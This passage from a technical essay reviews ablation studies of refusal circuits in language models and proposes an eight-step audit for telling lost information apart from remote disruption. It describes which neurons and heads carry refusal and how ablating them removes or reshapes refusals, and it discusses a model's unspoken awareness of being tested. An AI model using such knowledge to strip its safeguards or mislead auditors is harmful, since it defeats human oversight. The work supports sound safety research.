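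Even so, preserving the component does not prove that the neurons supplied information about the request. The replacement values are averages from reasoning text, but the ablation also applies them to the prompt, where the neurons' normal averages may differ. This could push every request away from refusal by a constant amount, much as steering does. Restoring the original component would correct either a constant push or a loss of information about the request. Restoring only the component's average would help to distinguish the two, because an average carries no information about the particular request.

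### What the unresolved share could contain

Feng and colleagues treat the unresolved 39% to 47% as an upper limit on the effect of unspoken awareness. They acknowledge that a difference between averages does not capture every direction that affects refusal, so while some of this share may well be unspoken awareness, some may be other refusal signals. The neurons may also respond to a wider suspicion about what the user wants. Of 19 words typical of QwQ's sentences about testing, 18 were also more common in its reasoning before refusals. All three would be local loss, but only the loss of unspoken awareness would support the claim that being tested made the model refuse.

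Remote disruption could also explain part of the share. The ablation holds thousands of neurons at constant values throughout the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, which may put the residual stream in an off-distribution state. Preserving the refusal component restores one of the stream's 5,120 dimensions at each layer and leaves the others disturbed. A later component that normally turns signs of harm into a refusal could then malfunction.

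The normal scores on mathematics and science are evidence against widespread damage, but not against disruption that mainly affects refusal. The random control is more informative, because ablating 20,000 random neurons caused no fall in refusal. The unresolved 47% is therefore unlikely to result simply from ablating many neurons. If disruption contributes much, it must come from something particular to the awareness neurons, such as larger outputs or later components that depend on them more. The researchers did not test whether the later layers received abnormal inputs. They also analyzed refusal only in QwQ, so the shares may differ in other models.

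### A refusal template

Two studies of refusal itself come closer to isolating local loss. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) looked for neurons that affect whether a model's first word begins a refusal. They selected 50 of the 350,208 MLP neurons in Qwen3-4B. Zeroing these reduced the gap between the scores for refusal words and compliance words by 64%, while zeroing 50 random neurons in the same layers changed it by 0.2%.

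By that score alone, most of the model's refusal depends on the 50 neurons, but after they were ablated, only three of the model's answers to 520 harmful requests gave harmful help, and all three included disclaimers. The form of the response changed in 80% of cases, most often from a stock refusal to a warning that the act was illegal or dangerous. The researchers conclude that the neurons control a refusal template and that the model's reluctance to help lies elsewhere.

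One of their own results, from a smaller test, fits this poorly. They counted 12 of 14 requests as changing from refusal to compliance, but they generated only 60 tokens per answer and may have counted warnings as compliance. An auditor who scored refusals the same way could report that an ablation had removed a safety behaviour when it had mostly changed the wording.

The case for local loss is strong for the first-word score. Liu and colleagues calculated how far the score should fall if the ablation only removed the 50 neurons' direct contribution to refusal. The measured fall was within 3.7% of this prediction, and the two correlated at 0.97 across 16 prompts. Later components are unlikely to have malfunctioned and compensated by equal amounts on prompt after prompt. The neurons also carry information about the request rather than just adding a constant push towards refusal. Setting them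 to their harmful-prompt values during harmless prompts accounted for 89.5% of the gap between harmful and harmless prompts, and made the model refuse all six harmless prompts tested.

In Llama-3.2-3B, by contrast, the measured fall exceeded the prediction by 11% for the smallest set of neurons and 37% for the largest, so later components added to the deficit. The excess could be local loss that reached the output indirectly. But with the largest set, about half of the answers were degraded, which makes remote disruption more likely.

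The same ablation in Qwen3-4B moved seven of 17 responses to prompts about suicide from unclear to a refusal. The researchers searched separately for neurons that affect suicide-related refusals, and about a third of those they found were not in the general set. They think the ablation removed neurons that soften the model's phrasing and left the suicide-specific ones intact. This is plausible, but it rests on 17 prompts, and they report no comparison with the predicted direct write for these prompts. A refusal is also not always the most protective answer for a person at risk. The result does show that "refusal neurons" is too broad a label, since removing them can increase refusals.

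An experiment on a smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B, shows how easily such labels mislead. Ablating 20 neurons stopped the model from abandoning correct answers when a user challenged them, which it had previously done on 36.7% of questions. Labeling these "sycophancy neurons" would be too narrow, because ablating 10 neurons in the same circuit also stopped the model from correcting false claims in users' questions, which it had previously done 51.5% of the time. The researchers propose that the neurons make the model second-guess whatever has just been stated, true or not.

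The neurons also may not compute the decision they express. When Liu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after its training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, all the weight changes above their threshold were in the attention blocks, and none were in the 50 neurons they had identified. They infer that training changed attention to route refusal signals through neurons that already existed. The deficit from ablating such neurons can therefore be local loss even when the model detects harm elsewhere.

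### From detection to refusal

In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) tried to trace that earlier step. They compared prompts that differ in one word, such as requests to make a "bomb" or a "model" from everyday items. Some attention heads, which they call detection heads, attended more to the harmful word. Later "refusal heads" wrote along a refusal direction while the model was answering.

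Zeroing the detection heads sharply reduced the refusal heads' output, while zeroing random heads had little effect. The random heads matched the detection heads in number but not in depth, so this is a weaker control than the one Feng and colleagues used. The researchers therefore also patched the detection heads' outputs between the paired prompts. The table shows how much of the gap in the refusal heads' output each patch explained. The interaction effect is the first value minus the second.

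| Model | Harmless output in a harmful run | Harmful output in a harmless run | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 30.3% | 65.5% | −35.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 70.6% | −36.0 |
| Guanaco-7B | 31.1% | 39.4% | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3% | 51.5% | −20.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.5% | 59.8% | −40.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.7% | 18.2% | −17.5 |

The first column is fairly good evidence, in five of the models, that the refusal heads normally use information about the harmful word, because patching keeps whatever the detection heads write for both prompts. Unpatched runs support this. In the three models tested, the detection heads wrote more strongly towards refusal on harmful prompts than on difficult mathematics or harmless requests that looked dangerous. But the measured outcome is the refusal heads' output, and the model might still refuse after losing 30% of that signal.

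The second column is larger in every model. The most likely reason is that other components also detect the harm in a harmful prompt. The mismatch between a patched signal for "bomb" and a residual stream that otherwise represents "model" could also contribute. An auditor who reported only the second column as the heads' importance would roughly double the estimate for Llama 2 and triple it for Qwen3.

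The Llama-3-8B results are a reason for caution about zero ablation. Patching the model's detection heads in a harmful run explained only 0.7% of the gap. But when Chu and colleagues zeroed the highest-ranked 1% of the whole circuit, the rate of safe responses to adversarial prompts fell from 75% to 2%. That ablation also removed refusal heads and neurons, which may produce most of Llama 3's refusals, and it may have removed constant outputs that later layers rely on. Chu and colleagues list no random control for this test, so the size of the fall does not show how much of it is local loss.

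The study's main practical result is that moderately scaling up the circuit's weights raised the rate of safe responses to one kind of attack from 43.2% to 69.7%, averaged over six models. Five of the six also refused harmless but suspicious-looking requests more often, so part of the gain may come from a general tendency to refuse more.

In Qwen3-4B, moderate scaling of the detection and refusal heads raised safe responses from 53% to 94%. When the researchers scaled the detection heads further, the rate fell back to 59%, and accuracy on a general knowledge test dropped from 70.3% to 43.5%. If later components had kept working normally, a stronger signal of harm should not have made the model less safe, so the reversal is a clear sign of remote disruption.

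## An audit procedure that tests for both sources of a deficit

The refusal studies each used some of the tests that can separate local loss from remote disruption, but none used all of them. Feng and colleagues, for example, ran a matched random control but did not check whether later layers received abnormal inputs. An auditor could combine the tests in eight steps. Researchers have tried most of these steps separately, mainly on small models and simple tasks, but no published audit appears to have used the full sequence.

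### Step 1: State the claim

Before ablating anything, the auditor writes down which component they think the behaviour depends on, which prompts will test this, what counts as a refusal and how small a deficit would still matter.

The claim also has to specify the ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven published studies and found that no two ablated in the same way. The studies differed in the replacement value, the token positions, the size of the components, and whether they cut whole components or single connections. They also differed in whether they damaged a clean run or repaired a corrupted one, and in whether they ablated the circuit or everything outside it.

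These choices change what the ablation tests. Miller and colleagues describe a tiny transformer, compiled from a hand-written program, that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". It uses one connection only to get the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. The connection is necessary under zero ablation, because zeros destroy this information. It is not necessary under resampling, because an activation from another input carries the same positions. Similarly, testing whether a model needs a component to refuse at all calls for a different ablation than testing whether it needs the component to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

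The auditor also chooses the unrelated tasks now, including harmless requests worded like the harmful ones, and sets some prompts aside for testing. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) chose its sets of heads using one sample of prompts and tested them on a fresh sample. These steps are good practice, though nobody seems to have measured how much they improve an ablation audit.

### Step 2: Vary the replacement and the strength

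The auditor replaces the component's output with zeros, with its average and with its outputs on other prompts, then moves the output in small steps between two natural values, as Ahmad and colleagues did.

The average should come from equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Miller and colleagues point out that mean ablation and resampling delete only the information that varies across the chosen prompts. An average over harmful prompts alone would therefore still signal harm, as an optimised constant can.

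It also helps to measure how far each replacement lies from the component's usual output. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, one choice of replacement for about a thousand heads was 2.5 times as far from their own outputs as the average was. This replacement pushed the model into states unlike any its late layers had received, and the test could no longer rank sets of heads.

If the deficit grows steadily from the first small step and appears with every natural replacement, local loss is more likely. If refusals hold steady and collapse only at activation values no prompt produces, remote disruption is more likely. The stepwise method has worked on true-or-false judgements and on GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit, but it has not been tested on refusal.

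### Step 3: Run matched controls

The auditor repeats the ablation on at least 19 matched random controls. Ablating each control should also change the residual stream about as much as ablating the target does. If the target's deficit falls within the range of the controls' deficits, the experiment provides no evidence that refusal depends on the target in particular.

The auditor also runs the target ablation on the unrelated tasks. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, offer two measures for this, which they call "kill" and "net":

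kill = (clean score − score without the circuit) / (clean score − score without any candidate component)

net = kill on the target task − average kill on the other tasks

Net is the kill on the target task, capped at 1, minus the average kill on the other tasks, where an improvement counts as 0. The cap matters because removing a circuit can do more harm than removing every head, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Suppose an ablation has a kill of 0.8 on refusal and 0.1, 0, −0.2 and 0.5 on four other tasks. The average for the others is (0.1 + 0 + 0 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.15, so net is 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65.

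An auditor who skips the unrelated tasks could easily choose the wrong components. In the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one version of EAP-IG matched the best methods on kill for four of five tasks, but its net score was negative for three. It tended to rank the same components highest across tasks.

Matched controls are the best-tested part of the procedure, though few studies match the size of the change to the residual stream.

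### Step 4: Measure later components and confine them

During the ablation, the auditor records the inputs and outputs of later components and compares them with those from ordinary runs. The auditor then repeats the ablation with Liu and Chen's clamping test, which holds each later neuron within its natural range.

If confining activity to its natural range restores refusals, activity outside that range probably caused part of the deficit. If it changes nothing, disruption is still possible, because the test can miss silenced neurons and abnormal combinations of activity. The recorded inputs may reveal these.

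Using confinement to explain a deficit is only a proposal, since Liu and Chen tested confinement on interventions meant to produce a new answer. They took the natural ranges from the same templated prompts they intervened on, and suggest that a separate set of natural prompts would be a stricter reference.

### Step 5: Restore later components

The auditor keeps the ablation in place and restores later components to their clean-run values, one at a time. If restoring a component brings refusals back, the ablation's effect passes through that component. The component was probably malfunctioning if its activity had been abnormal, and probably lacked information if its inputs and outputs had looked normal.

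Restoring only the component's usual average output gives a further clue, though this version is untested. If refusals return and the model still answers harmless requests, the ablation probably removed something constant that the component needed.

Sometimes restoration makes the deficit larger, which means the restored component had been compensating. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* removed GPT-2 small's name mover heads, the direct contribution of the backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backup heads at their original outputs prevented this increase and lowered the logit difference by 0.57.

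*Slaying the Hydra* uses the same idea to rank components. Ordinary patching made the backups seem about five times as important as the name movers (0.74 against 0.14). The name movers scored higher, at 1.16 against 0.60, when the results were averaged over many runs that held some later heads at their clean values.

Holding later heads fixed did not always help the search for circuits. In GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, holding all later heads fixed made the resulting circuits worse on every measure. In Qwen3, it made the circuits more specific to their task but lowered their other scores. An auditor should therefore report results with and without later heads held fixed.

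### Step 6: Ablate suspected compensators together

Any later component whose contribution rose after the ablation may be compensating for the target. The auditor ablates both together and compares the joint deficit with the sum of the deficits from ablating each alone. A much larger joint deficit suggests that either component can partly substitute for the other.

The auditor should also ablate the target alongside random partners, since a second ablation may do harm for unrelated reasons. *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that the backups' contributions grew as more name movers were removed, while those of matched random heads stayed flat.

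A joint ablation is also a larger lesion and more likely to push the model off-distribution, so it needs its own controls and confinement test. Researchers have tested joint ablation mostly on the name-completion task, where they already knew which heads to suspect.

### Step 7: Allow minimal retraining

The auditor trains only the ablated model's offsets, on text that contains no harmful requests or refusals, and gives an intact copy the same training. If the ablated model refuses again and still answers harmless requests, the information it needs probably survived the ablation. Otherwise, the auditor can conclude little. Researchers have tested brief retraining after deleting layers, but using it for diagnosis is a proposal.

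### Step 8: Plant a known mechanism

The auditor adds two components to a copy of the model, one that supplies information a harmless behaviour needs and one that supplies only a constant, and runs the whole procedure on both. If the procedure can't distinguish them, its result for the refusal component deserves little weight.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows why such a check is useful. The researchers tested whether models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms, and found no reliable evidence that they do. A method that could never detect a difference would have given the same result. They therefore trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed by direct ablation that six of these models used different components for each rule, and their method detected the difference in those six. The smallest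 difference their main test would detect 80% of the time was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model.

Liu and Chen's planted pathways served a similar purpose for successful interventions, but nobody seems to have planted the pair of components needed to audit deficits.

### An invented example

Suppose an auditor suspects that a group of attention heads is necessary for refusal. All figures in this example are invented. The mean ablations use averages over equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

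| Run | Harmful requests refused | Deficit (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 0 |
| Zero ablation | 30% | 60 |
| Mean ablation | 65% | 25 |
| Mean ablation of matched random heads | 85% | 5 |
| Mean ablation, later units confined | 70% | 20 |

An auditor who had used only zeros would report that the model needs these heads for two thirds of its refusals. But the deficit was 60 points with zeros and 25 with the average, so 35 points depended on using zeros. The average carries no more information about a particular request than zeros do, so losing that information is a poor explanation for the extra 35 points.

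The remaining 25 points may still include other kinds of harm. Ablating random heads costs 5 points, and confining later units recovers 5, which leaves

25 − 5 − 5 = 15 points

This subtraction is correct only if the two corrections remove different damage, and they may overlap. The random ablation may do its damage by pushing later units outside their range. If so, the calculation subtracts the same 5 points twice, and the right answer is 20.

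The auditor can help settle this with one more run, confining the later units while ablating the random heads. If refusals rise from 85% to 90%, the corrections overlap completely, and the difference between the two confined runs is 90 − 70 = 20 points. If refusals stay at 85%, the difference is 85 − 70 = 15 points.

Even then, the parts may not add up to the total. The harm from one change can depend on which others are present, so the size of each correction can depend on the order in which the auditor applies them. The auditor should therefore report a range, which here runs from 15 points with both corrections applied in full to 25 points with neither.

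Compensation could put the true figure above this range. Suppose mean-ablating the heads together with a suspected backup lowers refusals to 45%, while ablating the backup alone leaves them at 90%. The backup was then compensating for up to 20 points of the heads' contribution, which the auditor should report separately.

### Whether confinement erases real mechanism

Confining later units may undo local loss as well as disruption. Suppose a later unit's activity is between 2 and 5 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones. Ablation removes the signal of harm, and the unit's activity falls to 0. If the auditor recorded the unit's range only on harmful requests, confinement forces its activity back up to 2 and some refusals return. The auditor would then attribute the deficit to disruption, when it came from lost information.

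Recording the range on both kinds of request solves this case, because 0 is then an allowed value. But a real mechanism may use rare values that the recorded range leaves out. The auditor can check for this by running new prompts without any ablation while confining the later units to the recorded range. If refusals fall from 90% to 86%, the range is too narrow.

Switching off only the neurons that are normally silent should disturb less of the real mechanism. Liu and Chen tried this and found that it often missed pathways through neurons that are active in ordinary use. On those pathways it scored between 0.51 and 0.77 (0.5 is chance), while full confinement scored at least 0.82.

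Confinement can also trigger or block compensation. Liu and Chen warn that later layers may react to the clamping, which can make a decision seem to depend more on unusual activity than it does. Some later units may also compensate for an ablation by working outside their usual range, and confinement would stop them. A gain of 5 points could therefore be 8 points of repaired disruption minus 3 points of lost compensation. These checks don't fully rule out these effects, which is another reason to include the unconfined figure of 25 in the example's range.

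### Sampling error and unstable circuits

The 5-point gain from confinement may also be due to chance. Suppose the auditor used 200 harmful prompts, and confinement turned 20 answers into refusals and 10 refusals into answers. The net gain is 5 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 10. The auditor would need about 1,400 prompts to narrow the interval to 2 points either side, if responses kept switching at the same rate.

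Testing more prompts doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from the method. Wang and colleagues reported that their name-completion circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's performance when they ablated everything else. Miller and colleagues varied the test and got very different scores. When they ablated connections instead of whole components, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%. The score also depended on which name came first in the sentence, how many prompts went into the average used for ablation, and whether they calculated the percentage before or after averaging over prompts. Even with the method fixed, the score varied widely from prompt to prompt.

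The set of components that a search finds is also unstable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard repeated the search for a circuit on 100 random resamples of each dataset. The circuits' average overlap, on the measure that Li and Subramani used, was 0.56 across resamples, 0.79 across newly generated datasets and 0.80 across paraphrased prompts. The figure for resamples may be low partly because drawing with replacement repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of a large dataset's prompts each time.

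Changing the settings sometimes had a larger effect. In one Llama model, a different way of averaging scores and a different replacement value produced a circuit that overlapped by only 0.086 with the typical one. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a circuit will not change if the dataset changes by a limited amount. Stability does not show that a circuit is correct, though, because a biased method can return the same wrong circuit every time.

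Different circuits can also implement the same mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for copying words from five small models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare words largely worked on common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of a model's circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

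This weakens the claim that a component is necessary. If several sets of components can each support refusal, no component outside their common core is necessary on its own. The auditor should test each circuit on the prompts that produced the others before concluding that the model refuses in several different ways.

### Removing every combination of unimportant parts

Researchers often test a circuit by ablating everything outside it at once. A circuit can pass this test even when components outside it affect the model's behavior, because their effects can cancel out. Suppose one outside component pushes towards refusal by 3 and another pushes against it by 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only the first could stop the model from refusing.

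*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring the output to stay the same when any combination of the supposedly unimportant parts is removed, wholly or partly. Both components in the example would then count as important.

They applied this to a language model with only 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into 38,912 simple pieces, of which about 10,000 were in use, and trained a second network to predict which pieces each token needed. On average, a token needed 205. They could not try every combination, so they used gradient ascent to search for the most damaging ones.

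| Steps of search | Change in the model's predictions (KL divergence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

The decomposition withstood a short search fairly well but failed badly under a long one. Bushnaq and colleagues would like it to be more robust, but they don't think complete robustness is the right goal, because a thorough search can combine many tiny, accidental effects from pieces that hardly matter. They suggest aiming for robustness to the removals that people might realistically make.

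For refusal, these include any pruning the developer plans. An auditor could search for combinations of "unimportant" components whose removal stops refusals. Finding one would show that the model is fragile, but not that those components normally help it refuse. A search for the most damaging combination is very likely to find one whose removal puts the model in an off-distribution state, so the auditor should run the confinement test on any combination the search finds.

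### Cost on large models

Testing every component takes a lot of compute because each one needs its own run on every prompt. For the 350,208 neurons of Qwen3-4B, 1,000 prompts would take about 350 million runs. Méloux and colleagues had enough compute to calculate exact scores for individual connections only in GPT-2 small.

Learning which groups of components to test can be faster than testing each one separately. *Slaying the Hydra* trained such a search over the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B in 14 to 16 minutes on its slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for testing every head separately. The learned search was slower on the two smaller models. Neither approach covers every combination, since even thirty suspected components have more than a billion possible subsets.

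An audit of one suspected component takes less compute. It has 76 conditions: 15 versions of the ablation, 20 random controls, 21 confined runs, and 20 restorations or joint ablations. With 1,000 prompts per condition, the audit requires 76,000 responses. Repeating it on a copy of the model with planted components doubles that number. The auditor could screen conditions by the model's first word, but should score full responses before drawing conclusions.

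In their two largest models, Liu and Chen examined only every second MLP layer after the intervention, and no result shows that confinement works in models far larger than theirs.

### Permitted conclusions

The table gives the strongest conclusion that each pattern of results supports. Where several rows apply, the auditor should use the most cautious one.

| Result | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
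| Zeros cause a deficit, but natural replacements and a balanced average do not | The deficit depends on using zeros. It does not show that refusal needs information from the component. |
| The target does no more harm than matched controls | The ablation causes general damage. There is no evidence that refusal depends on this component in particular. |
| Confinement restores refusals, and has no effect on clean runs | Remote disruption probably caused part of the deficit. |
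| Refusals return after offset-only training on unrelated text, and the model still answers harmless requests | The information needed for refusal probably survived, so disruption is the likelier cause. |
| The deficit appears with every natural replacement, exceeds all controls and survives confinement, and the procedure correctly identified both planted components | Refusal on these prompts probably depends on information from the component. Report the size as a range. |
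| The deficit survives confinement, but nobody has run the planted test | Undetermined: local loss, or disruption within the natural range. |
| Ablating the component alone does nothing, but ablating it with a suspected backup stops refusals, and random partners do not have this effect | The component can support refusal, and another can replace it. It is not safe to prune both. |
| Neither single nor joint ablations cause a deficit | The model does not need the component on these prompts while its untested backups remain. |
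| The result changes with the prompts, the random resample or the search method | Undetermined. |
| The procedure confuses the planted components | Undetermined, whatever the other results. |

The invented example falls in the row for an audit without a planted test. Its deficit of 15 to 25 points exceeds the control and persists under confinement, but the auditor has not shown that the procedure would have detected disruption within the natural range. The auditor can report that refusal depends on these heads more than on random ones, but has not determined why.
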